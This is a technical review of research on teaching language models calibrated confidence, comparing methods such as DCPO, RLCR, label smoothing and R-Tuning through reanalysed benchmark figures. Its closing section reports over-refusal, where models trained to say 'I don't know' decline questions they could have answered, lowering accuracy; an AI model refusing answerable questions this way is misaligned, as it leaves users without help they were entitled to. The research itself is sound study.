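Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode switched off, on the DeepScaleR set of mathematics problems. They tested it on MATH-500, two years of the AIME competition and two years of the AMC, which is easier than the AIME. In this table, GRPO means training on correctness alone.

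| Average of five mathematics tests | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| Original model, written confidence | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, written confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR, written confidence | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO, written confidence | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO reportedly improves accuracy by 11.8 percentage points over the original model and beats RLCR by 4.3 points. The 11.8-point gain is measured against the original model when it did not have to state its confidence (first row), whereas the reported fall in ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 is measured against the original model when it did (second row). When both models state their confidence in writing, the accuracy gain is 14.4 points.

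Merely asking the GRPO model to state its confidence lowers its accuracy by three points, perhaps because it wasn't trained with that instruction. RLCR is 3.9 points less accurate than GRPO when GRPO isn't given the instruction, but only 0.9 points less accurate when it is. DCPO, which was trained with the instruction as RLCR was, avoids both losses.

DCPO improves on RLCR far more in accuracy than in calibration error. This is also true on the larger Qwen3-14B, where the published results average to 64.5% accuracy for DCPO, 59.8% for RLCR and 64.3% for GRPO, with an ECE of about 0.14 for both DCPO and RLCR. On three programming tests, DCPO averages 51.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.175, while RLCR averages 48.2% with an ECE of 0.186. DCPO's confidence scores also seem to separate right answers from wrong ones better on the hardest problems. On AIME 2025, its AUROC is 0.95 against 0.62 for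 RLCR, though the exam has only 30 problems, each attempted four times.

Small tests also account for most of RLCR's loss of accuracy. About three quarters of its 3.9-point deficit against GRPO comes from the two AIME exams. RLCR scores 32.8% on one and 24.1% on the other, while GRPO scores 42.5% and 29.2%. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, RLCR scores 90.2% and GRPO scores 90.4%.

Ma and colleagues do not report tuning RLCR separately. They list the same settings for every method, with groups of eight attempts, one learning rate, and a comparison after 120 training steps. Damani and colleagues used groups of 32 for RLCR. If confidence does add noise to RLCR's learning signal, small groups and a short run would hurt it more than the other methods, and a longer run might close the gap.

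The most direct test of decoupling applies the combined reward to the whole response and leaves the rest of DCPO unchanged. Accuracy falls from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubles to 0.258. This supports separate rewards, but another variant's result is a reason for caution about accuracy differences of this size. When the confidence target uses only the attempt's own outcome, accuracy falls to 58.7%, even though the confidence reward still isn't applied to the reasoning tokens. Either learning about confidence affects reasoning through the shared weights, in which case masking doesn't isolate the two, or accuracy varies by about two points between runs.

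### Reruns by other groups

Wang and colleagues used a different training framework to train the same model on the same problems with several methods. They evaluated it on eight mathematics test sets and eight on other subjects. They also included a two-stage method, based on *Rewarding Doubt*, that first trains the model on correctness and then trains only its confidence. The last three rows show results with a preparatory stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning.

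| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, maths | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 43.9% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.12 | 0.78 | 44.0% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Two stages | 65.6% | 0.17 | 0.81 | 43.7% | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |
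| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.10 | 0.85 | 44.8% | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| CalibSFT, then two stages | 67.6% | 0.14 | 0.87 | 45.6% | 0.19 | 0.74 |

RLCR's accuracy loss does not reappear in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Without the preparatory stage, RLCR is slightly more accurate than DCPO on mathematics and about as accurate elsewhere. DCPO has slightly better ECE on mathematics, but RLCR's confidence scores better separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues were promoting CalibSFT and had no obvious reason to favour either baseline.

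A difference of about one point in accuracy means little here. The two-stage method scores 1.4 points higher than correctness-only training on mathematics, even though its second stage gives no reward for right answers. RLCR's 1.2-point lead over correctness-only training is therefore not evidence that it improves the answers.

Most earlier experiments with Qwen models also found smaller accuracy losses than Ma and colleagues did. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiments, RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate than RLVR with both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. In Lee and Lee's mathematics experiment, it was 0.6 points less accurate with Qwen3-8B and 2.1 points less accurate with Qwen2.5-7B, but more than seven points less accurate with a Llama model.

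*Confidence Before Answering* (2026) compares joint and separate rewards for a model that states its confidence before it answers. The confidence reward rose further during training with separate rewards than with joint ones, while the accuracy reward was about the same. The separately trained confidence also had a lower ECE and Brier score on programming and factual questions, which were unlike the training problems. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found that separation mainly improved the answers.

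### Confidence stuck at a few values

Wang and colleagues attribute the calibration error that remains after joint or decoupled training to a different problem, which is that models rarely state low confidence to begin with. Before reinforcement learning, three recent open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and were nearly always confident even when wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model states, so a model that almost never states 40% gets little training signal toward it, even when 40% would have received a higher reward.

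They make this precise for a model that chooses among fixed confidence values. The push on the score for value *i* is:

push = π*ᵢ* × (*uᵢ* − *J*)

Here π*ᵢ* is the probability of stating that value, *uᵢ* is its expected reward and *J* is the average reward over all values. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence 99 times out of 100 and 40% the other time. With squared error, the push towards 40% is about 0.003. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be about 0.076, roughly 25 times as strong.

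During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, which suggests that the model changed the confidence levels it typically reported without getting better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath, a set of university-level problems, than on MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

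CalibSFT teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale beforehand. The model writes 50 solutions to each training problem, and each solution gets a half-and-half confidence target, as in DCPO. Wang and colleagues then select an equal number of solutions for each target value, so that low confidence is as common as high. The model learns to state its confidence from all the selected solutions, but it learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

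The extra training stage lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, on mathematics and on other subjects. Accuracy also rose by an average of 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 points on other subjects. Better confidence may not be the cause, since the stage also trains the model on its own correct solutions. On its own, before reinforcement learning, the stage slightly lowered accuracy on mathematics (58.5% versus 59.3%) and slightly raised it on other subjects (46.4% versus 45.4%).

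### Teaching confidence about existing answers

A developer who wants to protect accuracy can have one version of the model answer and another judge the answer. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, using Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each training example contained a question, the model's own answer and a label for whether the answer was right. The judging version learned to predict the label as a "yes" or "no" token. Its loss was the negative log probability of the correct label, which is a proper scoring rule.

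Kapoor and colleagues trained only small matrices added to the model. They also penalised the tuned model when its predictions drifted from the original model's, which lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.30 to 0.11 on average. About 1,000 labelled answers were almost as useful as 20,000. For open-ended questions, training the matrices, which changes the model's internal features, worked clearly better than training a small classifier on the unchanged features.

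They also tested whether the model's confidence depended on the answer or only on the difficulty of the question. They replaced the answers in the training data with other, incorrect answers but kept the original labels, so that only the question could help predict the label. The resulting model did about as well as the small classifier, but much worse than one trained on the real answers. The learned confidence therefore reflects both the question's difficulty and the answer. Little of it seems to depend on information that only the model has about itself, because Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's mistakes better than Llama 2 7B did.

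Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use a target that comes from repeated sampling instead of a single outcome. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers each training question several times, and another model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarities between these lists form a matrix with eigenvalues λ*ᵢ*, and the uncertainty score is the von Neumann entropy:

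*H* = −Σ λ*ᵢ* log λ*ᵢ*

The score is low when the answers mean much the same and high when they differ widely. Platt scaling then converts the score to a probability of being wrong, using an S-shaped curve fitted to held-out questions with known answers. Finally, the model receives a question and its own finished answer, writes a sentence or two about why the answer might be right or wrong, and states its uncertainty. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for coming close to the target and gives the full reward for any estimate within five percentage points of it.

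On 2,000 held-out trivia and search questions, this lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.07 and raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.82. A version trained with squared error against each answer's outcome reached an ECE of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.83. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so its higher ECE must come from how training went rather than from a bias in the reward. A smooth target between 0 and 1 may be easier to learn from than single outcomes. However, the entropy target depends only on the question, so a model that learned it perfectly would give the same confidence to a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question.

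Neither method should change accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues used separate versions of the model for answering and judging, and Jenane and colleagues can switch on their added matrices only after the model has answered. Jenane and colleagues do not report accuracy, so for their method this is an expectation based on the design, not a measured result.

### When the answers are part of the training text

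Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, also teach confidence from repeated samples, but their model learns to write the answer and the confidence together. The model first answers each training question 100 times. They use isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, to convert the share of samples giving an answer into the chance that the answer is right. They divide these probabilities into five equal bands, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, and append the band's label to the answer. They then train the model on both the answer and the label with the ordinary next-token loss.

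The table compares the original model, when asked for its confidence, with the trained one. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy at "high" or "very high" confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Ministral-8B | 63.7% → 60.1% | 0.59 → 0.69 | 64.3% → 76.6% |
| MMLU, Llama-3B | 61.3% → 53.2% | 0.55 → 0.74 | 64.7% → 75.9% |
| SocialIQA, Ministral-8B | 72.1% → 71.2% | 0.54 → 0.63 | 73.8% → 80.0% |
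| SocialIQA, Llama-3B | 68.5% → 65.3% | 0.55 → 0.78 | 71.2% → 83.3% |

The trained models are much better at identifying trustworthy answers, but they get fewer questions right in all four cases. Hager and colleagues call the drop in accuracy small. That is fair for Ministral on SocialIQA but hardly for Llama, which lost eight points on a 2,000-question MMLU test. They do not report ECE, because labels such as "high confidence" have no definite numerical value.

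Imitating wrong answers probably explains part of the drop in accuracy. A label such as "very low confidence" is most useful after a mistake, so the training set has to contain mistakes, and the ordinary training loss teaches the model to reproduce them. Hager and colleagues varied the number of wrong answers per question with Instruct-T5, a small model they had trained themselves. Going from no wrong answers to three lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7% and raised AUROC only from 0.72 to 0.76. A similar model that had already seen the questions in earlier training showed no clear drop in accuracy.

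This drop in accuracy is avoidable. CalibSFT includes wrong solutions, but for those it trains the model only on the confidence statement. The confidence-supervised fine-tuning of Jang and colleagues never trains on the answers. The trade-off that Hager and colleagues observed comes from applying the loss to wrong answers, so it isn't evidence that a model has to give up accuracy to learn its uncertainty.

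### Confidence on unfamiliar tasks

Separately trained confidence is useful in practice only if it works on questions unlike the training examples. Hager and colleagues leave this question to future work. Kapoor and colleagues found that their confidence estimates worked about equally well across subjects, including the social sciences, which hardly appeared in the training data. Models trained on multiple-choice questions also gave useful confidence estimates on open-ended ones, though transfer from open-ended to multiple-choice questions was easier.

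Programming was a harder test because the training data contained no programming. On 62 easy problems, the trained confidence ranked answers better than an untrained yes-or-no judgement for all three models tested. For Mistral 7B, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.85 and ECE fell from 0.70 to 0.21. For the other two, ECE rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.46 and from 0.53 to 0.56. One of these, Llama 2 7B, solved only two of the 62 problems, so its AUROC of 0.80 is weak evidence.

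Jenane and colleagues tested their trivia-trained model on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. ECE was 0.03 with the entropy target, against 0.32 for the original model and 0.33 for the version trained with squared error. Both trained versions had an AUROC of 0.67, so the entropy target was no better than squared error at helping the model recognise which mathematics answers were wrong. Its ECE was lower because the model's overall confidence happened to match its accuracy on this test, and it might not match on a test where the model succeeds much more or less often.

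## The case for preserving uncertainty during training

The methods described so far teach a model to express uncertainty. Other researchers argue that the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers already reflected much of this uncertainty, and that later training removed it. They conclude that developers should change that training instead of teaching the model to express uncertainty afterwards. The comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models support their premise, since tuning usually raised ECE far more than accuracy.

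### Why confidence keeps rising after the answer is right

Researchers call the usual target of 100% for the correct answer a one-hot target. The loss is cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to that answer. The model computes a score for each option, then converts the scores to probabilities. Training with cross-entropy raises the correct option's score in proportion to 1 − *p* and lowers every other score in proportion to that option's probability. The scores stop changing only when *p* reaches 1.

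Suppose a model gives 70% to the correct option of four and 10% to each of the others, so the loss is 0.36. With a step size of 1, a training step raises the correct option's score by 0.30 and lowers the others by 0.10. The correct option now has 78% and the loss is 0.25. A second step raises the correct option to 82% and lowers the loss to 0.19. The model's answer was already right before the first step, so accuracy on this question could not improve, but confidence rose by 12 percentage points.

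Cross-entropy produces overconfidence, even though it is a proper scoring rule, because a model can memorize its training answers. Near-certainty is then justified on the training questions, but it carries over to new questions, which the model gets right less often.

Xie and colleagues tracked this on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Between an early and a late stage of fine-tuning, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4%, while its ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.063. Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7%, and its ECE from 0.024 to 0.031. They describe the late gains in accuracy as marginal. That description fits Llama, but the further training removed almost 30% of Qwen's remaining errors and raised its ECE only slightly.

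The damage also depends on how many of the training questions the model could already answer. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on equal-sized sets of science questions that differed in the share it could already answer. When it could already answer all of them, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept climbing. When it could answer none of them beforehand, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, the model trained on questions it couldn't already answer also had the better AUROC, 0.85 against 0.77.

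Gekhman and colleagues found that prolonged training on unknown facts damages what a model knows, yet training only on known answers seems to produce the most overconfidence. Removing a quarter of the known examples improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another, so this is not a reliable solution. Wang, Shi and colleagues instead keep all the examples and soften the training only on those with a low loss, which the model probably knows already. They report that this reduced ECE for Llama3-8B by an average of 57% compared with standard fine-tuning, while maintaining task performance.

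Supervised fine-tuning may not be the training stage that harms calibration most. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a Mistral base model with a version that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, and with another that had also undergone direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answer people preferred over the one they rejected. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. They attribute this to preference training not using a proper scoring rule. However, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the Olmo2 model after successive stages of training and found that every method its developers used had harmed calibration.

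### Label smoothing

The most direct remedy is to change the target. Label smoothing mixes the one-hot target with an equal share for every option. With *K* options and a smoothing rate β, the target for option *k* is:

target = (1 − β) × (1 if *k* is correct, otherwise 0) + β/*K*

With four options and β = 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the correct option and 2.5% for each of the others. In the example above, training would still raise the correct option's probability from 70%, but only to 92.5%, and would lower it if it went higher. When a language model writes text, *K* is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, often over 100,000, so the correct token's target is almost exactly 90%.

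In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng instruction-tuned three open models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing. This table shows the MMLU results after training on one of those datasets, Tulu3.

| Model | Accuracy, β = 0 | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | ECE, β = 0 | ECE, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
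| Llama3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in every comparison, including those on two other tests, and never changed accuracy by more than 1.1 points. On MMLU, the average change in accuracy over the nine combinations of model and training data was 0.02 points. (Mistral and Gemma have identical figures on one test after training on one collection, so one set is probably a copying mistake.)

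Huang and colleagues attribute the original damage to a loss of diversity in the model's features, the internal numbers from which it computes its predictions. They rely on an earlier theorem that gives an upper limit for calibration error when a model is tested on data unlike its training data. The limit includes the term *d*/σ, where *d* is the number of features and σ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix. As features become redundant, σ shrinks and the term grows. With two standardised features, σ is 1 minus the size of their correlation, so the term is 2 when they are uncorrelated and 20 when their correlation is 0.9.

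Earlier studies found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse, and Huang and colleagues argue that smoothing helps preserve their diversity. Lost diversity is a weak explanation of the damage, because a higher upper limit on error allows a larger error but does not cause one. The theorem also limits classification error in the same way, yet instruction tuning often leaves accuracy intact. The continued push towards 100% confidence explains more directly why confidence rises while accuracy does not.

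Smoothing does not help every model. Among Llama3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, it improved the calibration of the largest but had much less effect on the smaller two. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the combination of a large vocabulary and a small hidden size, meaning few features per token. The size of the hidden state limits how far one token's score can rise above the rest. If the largest possible lead is *g*, the highest probability the model can give to any of |*V*| tokens is:

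1 ÷ (1 + (|*V*| − 1) × *e*^(−*g*))

If a token's logit can exceed the others by at most 12, the model can give that token a probability of at most 84% with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but only 39% with 256,000. A penalty on overconfidence does little for a model that can't become very confident, and label smoothing can't correct underconfidence.

Gemma2-2B seems to contradict this account, since it is small and has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens but benefited most in the table. Huang and colleagues attribute its benefit to a cap on its scores, which they believe lets a small model become overconfident. But a cap should limit how far one token's score can exceed the others, so this exception lacks a convincing explanation.

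### Anchoring to an early checkpoint

Label smoothing sets the same target confidence for easy and hard questions. Xie and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions with a smoothing rate of 0.05, which gives the correct one of four options a target of 96.25%. On ARC-Challenge, the smoothed Llama3-8B got 79.8% of questions right and had an ECE of 0.152. At that accuracy, a model with 96.25% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of about 0.16, so smoothing appears to have capped the model's confidence near the target without lowering it further on hard questions.

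Their own method, EUA-Cal, uses the model's early predictions to set a different target for each question. They save a frozen copy of the model when its calibration is good. Training then continues with the ordinary loss and two added penalties, one of which applies when the model's probabilities differ from those of the saved copy.

The other penalty uses the saved copy's features. For each answer class, Xie and colleagues compute a prototype by averaging the features of its training examples, giving more weight to those on which the copy was confident. They measure how closely an example's early features resemble each prototype and convert the similarities to probabilities, so an example between two prototypes has its probability split between the two classes. The penalty keeps the model's current predictions near these probabilities but doesn't directly constrain its current features.

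If the penalties have weights *a* and *b*, the loss on a single example is lowest when the model's probabilities equal:

(one-hot target + *a* × early prediction + *b* × prototype prediction) ÷ (1 + *a* + *b*)

The recommended weights are between 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose both weights are 0.2, the saved copy gives the correct option 50%, and the prototypes give it 40%. The best probability is then (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) ÷ 1.4, or 84%. If the saved copy and the prototypes both gave it 95%, the best probability would be 99%. EUA-Cal is therefore a form of label smoothing that softens the target more on questions where the early model was unsure.

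The table compares results from ordinary training and EUA-Cal, averaged over three runs. ResNet-50 is an image classifier trained from scratch on datasets with 10, 100 and 200 kinds of object. The language models start from pretrained versions.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% → 94.6% | 0.034 → 0.005 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 76.8% → 77.7% | 0.092 → 0.013 |
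| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 64.5% → 65.3% | 0.055 → 0.014 |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 81.3% → 80.9% | 0.172 → 0.036 |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Easy | 92.8% → 92.7% | 0.065 → 0.017 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 93.4% → 93.9% | 0.064 → 0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, ARC-Challenge | 91.5% → 91.7% | 0.081 → 0.020 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, ARC-Easy | 97.3% → 97.5% | 0.024 → 0.013 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, SciQ | 96.3% → 96.8% | 0.036 → 0.016 |

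Including a third language model, Llama3.1-8B, there are nine language-model comparisons. ECE fell in all nine, from an average of 0.083 to 0.024, while accuracy rose by an average of 0.16 points. On image classification, accuracy rose by an average of 0.27 points over 12 comparisons.

An ablation by Xie and colleagues supports the idea that preserving early uncertainty helps calibration. They kept both penalties but used a saved copy from late in training, when the model was more accurate but worse calibrated. This raised ECE from 0.036 to 0.097 for Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, and ECE also rose in the other five cases tested. The late copy was slightly more accurate in five of the six cases, so preserving early uncertainty may slightly reduce accuracy.

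For language models, the "early" copy is either the pretrained model itself or one that has had 5 to 15 steps of fine-tuning. The image classifiers, by contrast, don't start out calibrated. At epoch 40 (after 40 passes through the training images), ResNet-50 had a higher ECE on CIFAR-10 than at epoch 60 or epoch 200. It was best calibrated at epoch 60, when the training schedule first cut the learning rate. The epoch chosen for Tiny-ImageNet also fell at the first cut. The best time to save a copy may therefore depend on the schedule as well as on how long the model has trained.

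The benefit extends only partly to unfamiliar questions. After training on ARC-Easy, Llama3-8B's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.125 with EUA-Cal and 0.254 without it. On ARC-Challenge, EUA-Cal lowered ECE from 0.183 to 0.093, but it also lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 77.6%.

Xie and colleagues do not report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from lowering confidence in general. They also leave out of their comparison temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the scores by one number, fitted on labelled questions, before converting them to probabilities. Temperature scaling can't change which option scores highest, so it improves calibration on multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

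### Overconfidence from normalised rewards

Reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identify one cause, which is that GRPO divides rewards by their group's standard deviation. They trained models to predict the probability of partly random events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, and every attempt in a group was scored against the same outcome.

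Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of a model's attempts give 65% while the other half give 75%. The 75% prediction gets 0.14 more reward if the event happens and 0.34 less if it doesn't. Weighted by 70% and 30%, these differences almost cancel, so training barely favors either prediction.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty for a confident mistake the same size as the reward for a confident success. The higher prediction now gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, which averages to 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Training therefore favours 75%, and the same bias then pushes predictions still higher, toward the more frequent outcome.

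Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with a minimal artificial model that output a probability between 1% and 99% for questions in 20 categories. With the division, it output 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from a real experiment to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in cells. In the table, accuracy is the share of predictions on the correct side of 50%.

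| Task and version of GRPO | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, with division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Artificial, without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Gene experiment, with division | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Gene experiment, without division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

PPO and RLOO, which also don't divide by the standard deviation, produced models that were well calibrated and about as accurate. The comparison in the gene experiment probably exaggerates the harm a careful developer would see, because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated all versions at the same late step. The version with division had begun to earn less reward on validation questions much earlier.

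This bias affects probabilities that the model states and is scored on, unlike the concentration of probability on one solution that Ma and colleagues describe. It could also arise when a model states confidence in its own answers. If all the attempts at a question give the same answer, they are all correct or all incorrect, as in the example above. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for squared error, the penalty in RLCR, but did not train a model with that penalty. When a group of attempts contains both correct and incorrect answers, the rewards also vary with correctness, so their result doesn't show how strong the bias would be.

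### Recovering calibration without changing the answers

If tuning has hidden a model's uncertainty, its base model may still provide a usable estimate of it. Tan, Yang and colleagues have a tuned model answer a question, then run its base model on the question and answer. They use the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence. This leaves the answers, and therefore accuracy, unchanged.

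The table averages results across Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B. The first four tests require free-form answers. The table includes temperature scaling for comparison, although it needs labelled answers, unlike the base model's estimate.

| ECE, average of three models | Tuned model's probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
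| Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| WebQuestions | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| SQuAD | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| MMLU | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The base model's estimate is much better than the tuned model's on every test, but it is far from calibrated on three of them. The premise that models start out calibrated therefore holds better for some kinds of questions than others. *SupportCal* (2026) also uses base models as a reference and reports that they are generally better calibrated than their tuned versions on medical exam questions.

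Tan, Yang and colleagues also tried to avoid running the full base model. They trained a single linear map from the tuned model's final hidden states to the base model's, then applied the base model's output layer. For Llama3.1-8B on TriviaQA, this gave an ECE of 0.039, compared with 0.031 for the full base model and 0.173 for the tuned one. Much of the information needed for a calibrated estimate evidently remains in the tuned model's hidden states. Training seems to change how the model converts that information to probabilities more than it destroys it.

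These results are a reason to doubt that better calibration means better answers. Smoothing, anchoring and removing GRPO's division all reduced calibration error severalfold with little change in accuracy, and rescoring with the base model changed no answers. When a study compares uncertainty training only with ordinary fine-tuning, the apparent gain may also reflect damage that ordinary fine-tuning did to calibration. R-Tuning is open to this objection because its loss gives less weight to the answer, which could slow the rise in answer probabilities even if the model learned nothing about its own uncertainty. A third model, trained on the same answers with smoothed targets, would help separate the two effects.

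However, repair can't explain every improvement. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, the base model's written confidence was poor even before reinforcement learning, so RLCR did more than restore it.

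## Whether the accuracy gain is real

Calibration can improve without any change in the answers, so evidence of an accuracy gain has to come from counting right answers. Zhang and colleagues report more right answers with R-Tuning-U, and Jang and colleagues report more with confidence-supervised fine-tuning, but most other groups report about the same number or fewer. The groups disagree partly about which questions to count.

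### How selection raises accuracy

In the worked example used to explain the calibration scores, the model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly. If it declines the 40 questions on which it was only 50% confident, it gets 42 of the other 60 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises to 70%, although none of those answers has changed, and its accuracy over all 100 questions falls from 62% to 42%.

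Most of LLaMA-13B's apparent accuracy gain from R-Tuning-R on in-domain ParaRel questions came from which questions it answered. R-Tuning-R is the variant of R-Tuning that replaces the correct answer with an expression of ignorance wherever the base model failed. The tuned model answered 44% of the questions and got 87.06% of those right, while the untuned model got 41.53% of all the questions right. Zhang and colleagues also scored the untuned model on only the questions that the tuned model answered, and it got 78.51% of them right. The selection of questions therefore accounts for 37 points of the 45.5-point gain, and different answers account for the other 8.5.

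The same happens on the other tests. The last two columns give correct answers as a share of all questions. For R-Tuning-R, that share is its answer rate multiplied by its accuracy on the questions it answers.

| LLaMA-13B | Questions R-Tuning-R answered | Untuned, all questions | Untuned, those questions | R-Tuning-R, those questions | R-Tuning-R, all questions | Ordinary tuning, all questions |
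|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | 44.0% | 41.5% | 78.5% | 87.1% | 38.3% | 66.5% |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 30.2% | 34.5% | 69.0% | 76.1% | 23.0% | 41.8% |
| MMLU, in-domain | 42.5% | 41.4% | 55.5% | 57.5% | 24.4% | 43.0% |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 48.3% | 47.6% | 62.5% | 67.3% | 32.5% | 51.2% |

Even the 8.5 points don't measure the effect of learning uncertainty. Ordinary fine-tuning, with no mention of uncertainty, raised accuracy on all in-domain ParaRel questions by 25 points. Some of that gain probably comes from format, since the scoring program looks for the reference answer in the first few tokens of the output, and an untuned model may start with something else. A fair comparison would score the ordinarily tuned model on the same 44% of questions, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that score.

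R-Tuning-R chose well which questions to answer, judged by the model's accuracy before training. The untuned model would have got only about 12% of the declined ParaRel questions right. The ordinarily tuned model would have done much better on them. It answered 66.5% of all questions correctly, and at most 44 of those percentage points can come from questions that R-Tuning-R answered. The other 22.5 points or more must come from questions that R-Tuning-R declined.

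Selection can't explain the lead of R-Tuning-U, whose accuracy appears to cover every test question. That result needs a different check.

### Image classifiers that can abstain

Researchers in image classification had the same dispute earlier. In selective classification, a model declines to classify some images, and researchers compare error rates on the rest at a fixed coverage, the share of images the model classifies. *SelectiveNet* (2019) trains the part of a network that predicts together with the part that decides when to abstain, and credits its results to this joint training. The Deep Gamblers method adds an "abstain" class. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) also adds such a class and uses the model's own predictions during training.

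Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, doubted that the abstention mechanisms were responsible for the improvement. When they ranked images by the classifier's own class scores instead, results improved at every coverage and on every dataset, with no extra compute. They concluded that training to abstain had worked by producing a better classifier, rather than through the abstention mechanism itself.

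The CIFAR-10 error rates in *Self-Adaptive Training* allow a rough check of this conclusion. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. The rates are averages over three trials, converted here to errors per 10,000 images. The ordinary classifier declines the images for which its highest class probability is lowest.

| Errors per 10,000 images | Ordinary classifier | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
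|---|---|---|---|
| No images declined | 679 | 612 | 605 |
| 5% declined | 432 | 332 | 320 |
| 10% declined | 260 | 197 | 174 |

Declining 10% of the images removes 419 errors from the ordinary classifier, 415 from Deep Gamblers and 431 from Self-Adaptive Training. These numbers are similar, so nearly all of the trained mechanisms' advantage at that coverage existed before any images were declined. Declining 5% removes more errors from the trained mechanisms (280 and 285, against 247), but better classification still accounts for about two thirds of their lead. The figures for the ordinary classifier and Deep Gamblers come from earlier papers, so small differences in training may also play a part.

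The image results make R-Tuning-U's gain in language models more plausible but don't confirm it. They show that allowing for uncertainty during training can improve a model that then has to answer everything. But the improvement is about 0.7 percentage points, and *Self-Adaptive Training* attributes it to using the model's predictions in training, which is closer to the softened targets of Xie and colleagues than to R-Tuning's added phrase. An image classifier also learns its classes from these training examples, whereas a language model has learned most of its facts before fine-tuning starts.

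These findings agree better with another R-Tuning result, that the learned probability of "sure", used alone, usually ranked answers worse than agreement between samples. In both fields, what a model learns about when to abstain seems to matter less than the quality of its ordinary predictions.

### Right answers lost to refusals

A model that selects which questions to answer may decline some it could have answered, which researchers call over-refusal. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which training a model to say "I don't know" lowered accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions.

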